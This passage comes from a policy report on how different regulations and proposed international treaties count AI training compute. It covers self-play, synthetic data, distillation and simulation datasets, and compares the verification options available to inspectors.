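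The study therefore conflicts with recital 111, which includes synthetic data generation in the compute to be counted. Erben and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but don't resolve it. The Commission's guidelines compromise by counting private synthetic data but not the public kind. Counting every sample also accounts for varying rejection rates, if the developer kept records. It doesn't help a developer that buys text from a closed model, as Microsoft did for phi-4, because only the seller knows how much compute each token took.

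AlphaProof's compute total depends heavily on which rule is used. Updates to its network took about 5,000 TPU-days, including pre-training. The two-question test also counts the proof searches, which depend on the current network, bringing the total to about 84,000 TPU-days. If DeepMind kept its translations of problems into Lean private, the Commission's cumulative rule would count the translation work too, for a total of about 184,000 TPU-days. These figures measure chip time, and the gaps in FLOP are probably smaller.

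The second question is harder to apply when a model writes its own training data in advance. Erben and colleagues consider Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI that learned people's preferences through direct preference optimization. The developers collected answers to a set of prompts, some from Tülu itself and some from other models, and had a strong model grade them. They then trained Tülu to favor the better answer in each pair, using a frozen copy of it for comparison. Erben and colleagues count the training and the frozen copy's forward passes, about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total. They leave out the compute used to write and grade the answers, even those Tülu wrote, because other models could learn from the same answers.

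A developer could apparently use this test to lower its count. If a model writes a million attempts before a stage of training begins, they are reusable data and apparently don't count. If it writes them a few thousand at a time during reinforcement learning, each batch depends on the model's current state, so it does count. The compute per attempt is the same in both cases. Training on old attempts usually works less well, which limits how much a developer could lower its count this way, but the test still creates an incentive to generate data in larger batches.

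In Tülu's case, the amounts are about 1/80,000 of its other training compute. To avoid paperwork over such small amounts, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together take less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. This exemption would cover most uses of synthetic data in language models up to 2024. Even for phi-4, which Epoch AI considers an extreme case, generation took only about 20% of the total. The exemption would never cover self-play in AlphaGo Zero, where only the network updates are small enough to skip.

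They also want developers to estimate their compute both from the hardware and from the model's design, and to report the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates multiplied together). If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is within a factor of about 1.18 of both. This works only if both estimates cover the same activities. Suppose the same chips also generated reusable data, which the study excludes, using nine times as much compute as the updates. The hardware estimate would then be ten times the other, and the mean would be about 3.2 times the compute used for updates, which matches neither the updates nor the total.

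Erben and colleagues also disagree with the Commission about combined models. If a developer merges ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP into one, the Commission would count 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, or 10²⁵ FLOP, because combining models doesn't add their abilities together. They admit that developers could use this rule to hide compute, but know of no evidence that anyone does.

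### The industry's narrow count

In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI companies, published an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The brief proposes a narrow count, based on the principle that only operations that make the final model more capable should be included.

The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude recomputation because it adds operations without improving the model. The backward pass uses results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often store only some and calculate the rest again. Repeating a whole forward pass would raise the compute for a training step from six operations per parameter to eight, or by a third.

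The Forum also leaves out discarded versions and branches, because the final model doesn't explicitly contain any information from them. It accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, it would have the developer report only the best one per period (six months, for example), since assessing every variant would be very expensive and add little information.

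The brief mentions neither synthetic data nor self-play. Its title and most of its advice concern training a single large model on existing data, which is what its members normally did at the time. Its principles could support either counting or excluding the compute used for AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, since the games aren't part of the final network but clearly made it capable.

Erben and colleagues agree with much of this, including that discarded runs should be excluded. They also worry that every extra category would mean more records for developers to keep and regulators to check.

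### Counting everything a project spends

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) worry that developers will exploit whatever a rule leaves out. If a rule doesn't count the compute used to train teacher models, a developer near the threshold can put most of its compute into a teacher and very little into the student. They would therefore count all the compute a developer uses for a project.

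This includes operations that weren't strictly necessary, such as multiplying by zero in a network where many values are zero. It also includes work done apart from the final training run, such as creating data or training a teacher model, and work that didn't lead to the final model, such as evaluations and discarded branches. Developers sometimes train several models in different ways and release the best one, and Casper and colleagues consider the unreleased models an integral part of the development process.

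Casper and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose developers reported direct costs of less than $6 million. V3 gained some of its ability through distillation from another of the company's models, DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million didn't include R1's training. Casper and colleagues conclude that the real cost was much higher, but they can't say by how much because DeepSeek hadn't published R1's costs.

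One of the two exceptions Casper and colleagues make is for open resources that a developer gets free from others, such as a public dataset. Anyone can already use these resources, and it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into them. To stop developers from publishing half-finished work to exempt it, Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before the project began. Their definition of a developer includes formal partners, so having a partner publish the data wouldn't exempt it either. A company could still publish its simulations and wait six months, but it would lose time and let its competitors use the data.

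The other exception, meant to avoid discouraging safety work, is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemized report that auditors could check. Erben and colleagues reject such exemptions because safety techniques often also make a model more capable, and the two effects are hard to separate. The Commission takes a middle position, excluding evaluations and red-teaming but counting any safety training that changes the model's parameters.

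The case for counting discarded work is strongest when a developer trains ten complete models and releases the best. This is equivalent to generating 100 samples and keeping 10, where the Commission counts all 100. The case is weaker for general research. Casper and colleagues accept that it is often unclear which project a piece of research belongs to, and they rely on the itemized reports to keep developers honest. How research is assigned matters a great deal, because final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research-and-development compute spending in 2024. Dividing the other nine-tenths among that year's models would raise the average model's total about tenfold, and each model's total would depend heavily on how the company divided it.

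Casper and colleagues also propose a separate cost threshold, and crossing either threshold would trigger the rules. They point out that a developer could stay under a single limit by switching between machine-generated data, which takes a lot of compute but costs little, and human-written data, which costs a lot but takes no compute. Scientific simulation is a stronger reason for a cost threshold than their example. The core-hours for OMol25 would cost about 160 times as much as the GPU time for the UMA models, but involved only five or six times as many operations.

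Erben and colleagues consider cost thresholds workable but harder to administer. The price of a FLOP falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year, so a fixed sum buys more compute over time. There is also no standard for whether training costs include salaries and experiments. They cite an estimate that the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP corresponded to about $7 million.

### Operations of unequal value

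The joint piece by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter points out that any compute total, however defined, treats all operations as equally useful, when they aren't. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which was probably the older model GPT-4o with additional training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems. In its most intensive setting, o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and the same amount of extra pre-training would hardly have changed the scores. Part of the gain, however, came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering.

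For generated data, too, adding up all the operations correctly measures the compute used but is a poor guide to how good the resulting model is. About 3% of OMol25's calculations were enough to train a fairly accurate model, and adding the other 97% reduced its error by a third. Tools such as web search or a programming environment can also make a finished model much more useful without further training, so they don't appear in its compute total.

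Like Heim and Koessler, the writers would still have regulators use compute as a first filter, because they expect the most capable models to keep coming from the largest compute budgets. They suggest testing the selected models directly. The AI Act already allows something like this, because the Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk on other grounds even if its compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP.

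Another response is to adjust the count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing an existing model, for example through distillation, can reduce training compute by up to about a factor of ten, and recommends that regulators take this into account. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could then count as up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and regulators wouldn't need to trace the teacher model's training. But the factor of ten is very uncertain because it comes from experiments that weren't designed to measure it, and regulators would need a different factor for each technique.

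Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute as pre-training plus post-training and leaves out ancillary compute such as synthetic data generation, according to a note in the joint piece. Its entry for AlphaGo Zero, however, includes self-play. A regulator who used Epoch AI's database to choose a threshold would be comparing a figure for a game-playing system that includes data generation with figures for language models that leave it out.

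### Definitions in US law

The US federal government briefly had a reporting threshold aimed at narrow systems. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as proteins or DNA, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If the order had still been in force in 2026, it would have applied to the largest version of Biohub's protein language model ESMC, at 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP, but not to AlphaFold 2, whose training updates took about a hundredth as much compute.

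The order referred only to the computing power used to train a model and didn't say which activities that included. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers read it as covering pre-training and post-training, but not generating synthetic data. Pistillo and Villalobos thought it was unclear whether even fine-tuning counted, and proposed counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose that figure because, in the data they examined, fine-tuning began to improve performance by a statistically significant amount at about 14%.

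Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it covers models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks, using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Reinforcement learning normally requires the model to generate attempts, so the compute for those probably counts, but the definition doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models. A Go program or a protein model would be exempt regardless of its compute, because it can't do a wide range of tasks.

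New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's law by covering some distilled models. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute, and to models distilled from one of these if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. Distillation from a large teacher could therefore have brought a student under the law, though the teacher's compute would not have been added to the student's total. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes an amendment that removed both the distillation rule and the cost requirement, leaving a definition close to California's. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

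The original New York law covered a model that wasn't distilled only if it exceeded both the compute and cost limits, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying under either one. Casper and colleagues treat the limits as independent, so a developer would have to stay under both.

### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the main kinds of compute in specialized systems, even though the laws exempt most of those systems. "Not mentioned" means the rule's wording doesn't address the activity, so a court or regulator could decide either way.

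| Kind of compute | EU, lower threshold | EU, upper threshold | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-play and rollouts | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Probably |
| Private simulations or synthetic data that other models could use | No | Yes | No | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
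| Public data from another group | No | No | No | Not mentioned | No | Not mentioned |
| Public data from the same developer | No | No | No | Not mentioned | Yes, if recent | Not mentioned |
| Database searches to prepare training data | No | Probably | No | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Training a private teacher model | No | No | No | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Experiments and discarded runs | No | No | No | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
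| Search when the finished system is used | No | No | No | Not mentioned | No | Not mentioned |

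## How an international treaty could count it

Under existing laws, crossing a compute threshold mostly means more reporting and testing. Several research groups have proposed treaties that would ban training above a certain amount of compute, so the counting rule could decide whether a project is legal. Checking the reported figures would also matter more, because rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the existing regimes it covers has an independent technical way to verify such figures.

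In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which gives the full text of one such treaty and a commentary on each article. The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

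### The limits in the draft

| Threshold | FLOP | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² | Above this, a developer must report the run in advance and get approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ | Bans larger runs that train an existing model further |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ | Bans all larger runs |

Training below 10²² FLOP needs no approval. The ban starts slightly below the compute used for leading open models in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold that low because better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year.

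The draft also requires any group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. This requirement therefore makes it impractical to break the training limit outside declared facilities.

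### What belongs to a training run

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" using gradients or other search or learning methods. Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play". It doesn't explicitly count the operations used to play the games, but it defines the run as the whole process, and the games are most of that process, so the natural reading is that they count. Erben and colleagues note that self-play is emerging in language models, so the wording could affect more than board games.

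The same reading would include AlphaProof's proof searches and the attempts that language models make during reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2's total compute in this stage was about 5.5 times the compute used for updates. If attempts count, the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP would leave a project with the same ratio about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP for updates.

The definition also includes large hyperparameter searches, in which developers train many versions of a model to find the best settings. The EU excludes experiments like these.

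The draft doesn't mention separate simulations or database searches, neither of which changes an AI's parameters. If a developer finishes this work and stores the results before training, the training run apparently starts only afterward. Simulators that run during training, such as OpenAI Five's game servers, are a borderline case. Counting everything would raise OpenAI Five's total from 6.7 × 10²² FLOP to about 10²³, and either total would require approval.

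### Applying the draft to AlphaGo Zero and OMol25

The following figures are calculations from the estimates in earlier sections. They don't come from the draft.

AlphaGo Zero's larger run used 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for updates, about a sixteenth of the Monitored Threshold. If only updates counted, DeepMind wouldn't have had to report the run. With self-play included, the total is 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 33 times the threshold and a third of the level at which training is banned, so DeepMind would have needed approval from both governments.

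The calculations for OMol25, the dataset of molecular energies and forces, took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The most optimistic conversion from core-hours gives at most 9.5 × 10²³, just below the threshold for the ban. But these calculations seem to fall outside the draft's definition of a training run, so it would count none of them.

If they did count, the result would depend on the draft's rule for number formats. Under that rule, the count is the number of operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A developer can't lower its count by switching to 8-bit numbers, because each 8-bit operation still counts as one. Longer formats can raise the count, and quantum chemistry normally uses 64-bit numbers. The draft includes no method for converting 64-bit operations into 16-bit equivalents.

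| How one 64-bit operation counts | OMol25 total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| As one operation | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| As four, in proportion to the number of bits | 6.4 × 10²³ |
| As 35, by how much faster a typical GPU runs 16-bit arithmetic | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |

Counting by bits is the most likely reading, since the draft measures chip capacity as speed multiplied by the number of bits. Counting by speed would put OMol25 far above the ban threshold. A conversion rule written for neural networks could therefore ban a chemistry dataset if a later amendment added simulations to the count. Networks trained in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic perform about equally well, so there is little reason to give longer formats much extra weight when measuring AI capability.

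### Inference, data and exceptions

Under Article VII of the draft, inspectors would monitor chips in declared facilities, mainly to catch prohibited training. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, require operators to declare their workloads, and rerun some of those workloads. Owners could still run existing AI models, and the commentary also allows work unrelated to AI. Owners could therefore use monitored chips for both of the main ways to generate training data, running a model and running a simulator.

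One suggestion in the draft is to slow the connections between chips, because training by 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth than inference. This would help inspectors distinguish training from inference, but it wouldn't help them distinguish a chatbot's answers to customers from text generated to train another model. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. In August 2025, they didn't think existing models were clearly capable enough for this to be a serious problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing legal regimes that set training-compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty tied to inference.

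The post-training limit would apply to systems that keep training while in use. AlphaProof's extra training on its three benchmark sets took about 345,000 TPU-days. At 10% utilization, that is 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 27 times the limit if it counts as one run. A prover that only searched, without changing its parameters, would have no limit on its total compute.

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and materials science, remains legal. The draft's definitions list "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models, along with network designs and training algorithms. A new way of generating data for general models could therefore be restricted research, but using a known method on a larger scale would not be. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques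 on an approved list, so the technical body could leave out any data generation method it considers dangerous.

Developers of these larger runs must give the technical body supervised access to all their training code and data, along with an estimate of the total FLOP. The body can ask for further documents, and it can refuse a run if the access is insufficient. Inspectors would see any private dataset used and could ask how much compute went into making it, even though the draft doesn't require developers to report that. This duty applies only to runs above the Monitored Threshold, so it would cover UMA-L, the largest of Meta's molecular models, at 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, but not UMA-M at 2.3 × 10²¹, although both were trained on data from the same simulations.

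The technical body could also make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. An exception could allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP with oversight, or make approval the default for a smaller run. Either the US or China could veto an exception. Chemistry models would probably be good candidates, but their developers would have to rely on officials to decide, because the treaty itself would not guarantee them an exception.

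### Limits in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing agreements on AI. Four of them set thresholds: the draft above, a 2025 plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button" on AI development, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). Some of these four also limit computing speed, measured in FLOP/s.

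| Proposal | Ban, total FLOP | Ban, FLOP/s | Monitoring or license, total FLOP | Monitoring or license, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | None | 10²² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, which is more than the ratio of total compute to update compute for almost any system in this report. With a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, it makes no difference whether OMol25's compute counts, because it is less than 1/6,000 of the threshold. The counting rule matters for scientific and game-playing systems only if the threshold is low.

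Some earlier proposals set even lower thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP in proposals from 2023 and 2024. At 10²¹ FLOP, a count of updates alone would include AlphaFold 2 but still miss AlphaGo Zero. The paper also mentions disagreement over whether to count only pre-training or to include post-training and use.

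### How five counting rules would change the result

A treaty could count only the compute used for updates, or it could also count data generation that depends on the current model, all private data generation, or all past computing that contributed to the model. A fifth option is to limit hardware, whatever its use. The table applies the first four rules to five systems, using the draft's thresholds. "Free" means below 10²² FLOP, "approval" from 10²² to 10²⁴, and "ban" above that. All the figures are calculations.

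| System | Updates only | With model-dependent generation | With all private generation | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 6.3 × 10²⁰ (free) | 3.3 × 10²³ (approval) | 3.3 × 10²³ (approval) | 3.3 × 10²³ (approval) |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2.1 × 10²¹ (free) | 2.1 × 10²¹ (free) | 4.4 × 10²¹ (free) | 4.4 × 10²¹ (free) |
| UMA-M, if OMol25 were private | 2.3 × 10²¹ (free) | 2.3 × 10²¹ (free) | 1.6 × 10²³ (approval) | 1.9 × 10²³ (approval) |
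| AlphaProof | 1.6 × 10²³ (approval) | 7.8 × 10²³ (approval) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ (ban) | Higher (ban) |
| Phi-4 | 8.4 × 10²³ (approval) | 8.4 × 10²³ (approval) | 1.05 × 10²⁴ (ban) | Higher (ban) |

The AlphaProof figures assume 40% utilization for updates and 10% for searching and translating. If utilization during search were 20%, the search alone would put AlphaProof over the ban threshold. Phi-4 is so close to the limit that a small error in Epoch AI's estimate of its synthetic data could change the result. The full history of these two systems would also include the compute used to train Gemini and GPT-4o, which their developers haven't published.

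### Counting updates only

This rule would put very little burden on science, but it would miss self-play altogether. Of the systems above, only AlphaProof, phi-4 and a few of the largest scientific models, such as UMA-L, would need approval.

Inspectors could check the count by rerunning part of the training. The developer would save the network at regular intervals. The inspectors would start from one saved version, train it on the recorded data, and see whether this produces the next saved version. They could then calculate the total from the size of the network and the number of examples.

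The harder task is to show that the chips did nothing else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes compute accounting, in which inspectors add up all declared and verified work and compare the total with what the chips could have done. The operator passes if too little capacity is left over for a prohibited run. Some mismatch is normal. A developer may declare 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵, because some calculations were repeated to save memory.

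Self-play would leave a far larger gap. AlphaGo Zero's updates account for 0.2% of its operations, so an operator who declared only the updates would have to explain the other 99.8%. Inspectors would need records of data generation on AI chips even if the treaty didn't count it, so much of the practical reason to leave it out disappears.

### Adding generation that depends on the model

The draft seems to do roughly this. It would count AlphaGo Zero's games, AlphaProof's searches and the attempts made during reinforcement learning. Few academic projects would be affected. NanoProof used 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including its final test, and the drone racer Swift used less than 10¹⁵ FLOP. Larger self-play projects would need approval even if the resulting system could only play a board game, so an exception for games would make sense.

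Inspectors could check self-play by replaying some of the games. They would need the version of the network that played each game and the random numbers it used. Replaying a 211-move AlphaGo Zero game takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 28 seconds on an H100 at 40% utilization, so a sample of 1,000 games would take about eight hours. Small rounding differences between chips could change some moves, so inspectors would have to allow for imperfect matches.

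Replaying stored data can't reveal attempts that the developer threw away. AlphaProof's training data, for example, doesn't include any record of its failed searches. Inspectors would need hardware logs to see that the chips had been busy, and records of the failures to know what the chips had been doing.

### Adding all private data generation

Including every private source would count phi-4's synthetic text, AlphaProof's translated problems, and a private equivalent of OMol25. It would also place a much heavier burden on ordinary science. A drug company might have decades of simulations run by people who had no reason to count operations, and it would have to estimate the operations used for all of them before training a model. Publishing the data would remove it from the count, as under the EU's rules.

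Simulated data is in some ways easier to check than self-play. Anyone with the structure of a molecule and the program's settings can repeat a quantum-chemistry calculation and compare the answer, without knowing anything about the model trained on the data. Recalculating 1,000 random structures from OMol25 would take about 47,000 core-hours, or $940 at two cents per core-hour. Inspectors could use the sample to confirm that the labels are genuine, and could estimate the total compute by multiplying the average per label by the size of the dataset. The estimate would miss discarded calculations, such as the nine-tenths that Meta left out of its crystal dataset.

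For text bought from a commercial language model, inspectors would need the seller's records.

### Counting the full causal history

The broadest rule would add up every computation that contributed to a model, however indirectly. It would include the base model, any models that wrote or selected the data, the simulations behind public datasets, and everything that went into those. Such a rule needs a starting date, because otherwise developers would have to trace computations back to the first computers. Data that provably existed before that date could be exempt, so a developer who used only old text and images would not have to trace how they were produced.

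Aguirre would similarly cap "the total compute going into any AI model output" at 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers would have to report totals above 10²⁵ FLOP or rates above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They would start with well-documented estimates every quarter, and later attach a cryptographically certified total to each output. A standards organization would work out the details of the accounting standard. Aguirre says the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines are less precise than this standard should be and include less compute.

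Of these rules, only counting the full history still includes the compute used to make a dataset once the dataset is published. It also includes the training of teacher models, which every narrower rule in the table omits. But it would be very restrictive at the draft's thresholds. A student who trained a tiny network on OMol25 would start at 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP and need approval from two governments, though the training itself might take an afternoon. Any model that learned from the answers of a 2025 frontier model would exceed the ban threshold from the start. A broad count therefore needs a high limit, and Aguirre's is 1,000 times the draft's.

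Inspectors would need records of where each dataset came from and how much compute went into it (data provenance), which many existing datasets lack. They could rerun a sample of simulations but couldn't retrain every model in the chain, so they would have to rely on records certified when the work was done. That could work for new data but not for old. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

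### Limiting hardware whatever its use

A limit on chips avoids the question of which operations count. Sixteen H100s running at 50% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic can perform about 5 × 10²³ operations a year, whether those are updates, games or simulations. AlphaGo Zero's larger run would take about eight months on these chips, including 11 hours for the updates. A group that wanted to work faster would need a larger cluster, which the draft would require to be in a declared facility.

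The burden would fall on anyone with a lot of chips, including researchers who use GPUs to simulate proteins or the weather and never train a model. Under the draft, they could keep their chips and continue their work in a monitored facility, sometimes remotely. The draft also aims to keep AI chips apart from most other hardware to make monitoring easier. This separation would be awkward for robotics groups whose simulators use CPUs and GPUs together, though Scher and colleagues say it isn't strictly necessary.

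Inspectors could start with sales records and registers of chips, then visit the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with the capacity of 10,000 H100s is mostly detectable from satellite images if nobody is hiding it, because its cooling equipment is unusually large. A facility with the capacity of 1,000 looks much like other commercial buildings, and one with the capacity of 100 fits in a shipping container. They conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips would become infeasible before the other parts of enforcement do. Their figure of 10,000 relies on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

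They also restrict their analysis to AI accelerators, leaving CPUs and consumer GPUs for later research. This excludes the kind of servers that OMol25 ran on. The draft is less clear about which hardware it covers. Its definition of AI chips can include hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI, and it lists "every supercomputer" as an example of a cluster that needs monitoring.

Extending the limit to all CPUs would be drastic. The estimate used for core-hours puts a server core's peak at 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so 16 H100s equal about 400,000 cores, or 100,000 if each 64-bit operation counts as four. Finishing OMol25 in a year would take about 750,000 cores. A limit at that level would cover the largest ordinary data centers, most of which run websites and databases, and inspectors would have to find out what all those machines were doing.

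Restricting number formats would be a less intrusive way to check simulations on AI chips. The draft would let the technical body restrict the precision of chips to separate AI from other work. A chip limited to 64-bit arithmetic could still run quantum chemistry but would train neural networks very slowly. A chemistry group could accept this restriction instead of having inspectors look at its data.

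### When leaving generation out matters

Anyone, including a violator, can download public data such as OMol25 for free. Adding 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to a model's official total for using that data wouldn't make the model any harder to train, and the larger total would matter only to a developer who reported it honestly. A treaty could restrict the publication of dangerous data or lower its threshold for updates, but counting past computation would achieve very little against violators.

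Private data generation is different because it needs hardware while the data is being generated. If it runs on AI chips, the capacity limit covers it even when the counting rule doesn't. Coverage is weakest for private simulation on CPUs, which the draft probably doesn't count as training and which inspectors focused on accelerators would not see.

That gap seems tolerable for a treaty about superintelligence. Quantum-chemistry data makes a model better at chemistry, and there is little reason to think it would produce a general system that could threaten humanity. The gap would matter more for a treaty that also aimed to stop narrow tools from helping people make weapons. Aguirre suggests that an expert virology system might need stricter rules even if it is narrow and can't act on its own. A direct rule on the subject matter would probably work better for such a system than a compute threshold,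 since the system may use little compute however it is counted.

For general models, the main concern is text generated by other models. A limit on updates restricts how much text a model can learn from, but not how much compute goes into choosing good text. In the earlier example, where the teacher is ten times the model's size and 10 of every 100 samples are kept, generation takes about 33 times as much compute as the updates. A run with updates just under 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore involve about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of generation. That would take about 2,600 H100s running for a year at 40% utilization, far above the hardware limit.

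Inspectors at a declared facility would see all that activity. But the draft permits running existing models, so without a rule that counts the activity, they might have no grounds to object. They could still refuse the training run if the method wasn't on the approved list, or ask where the data came from. Counting private generation would give them a numerical limit to enforce, and the hardware logs would already contain most of the evidence.
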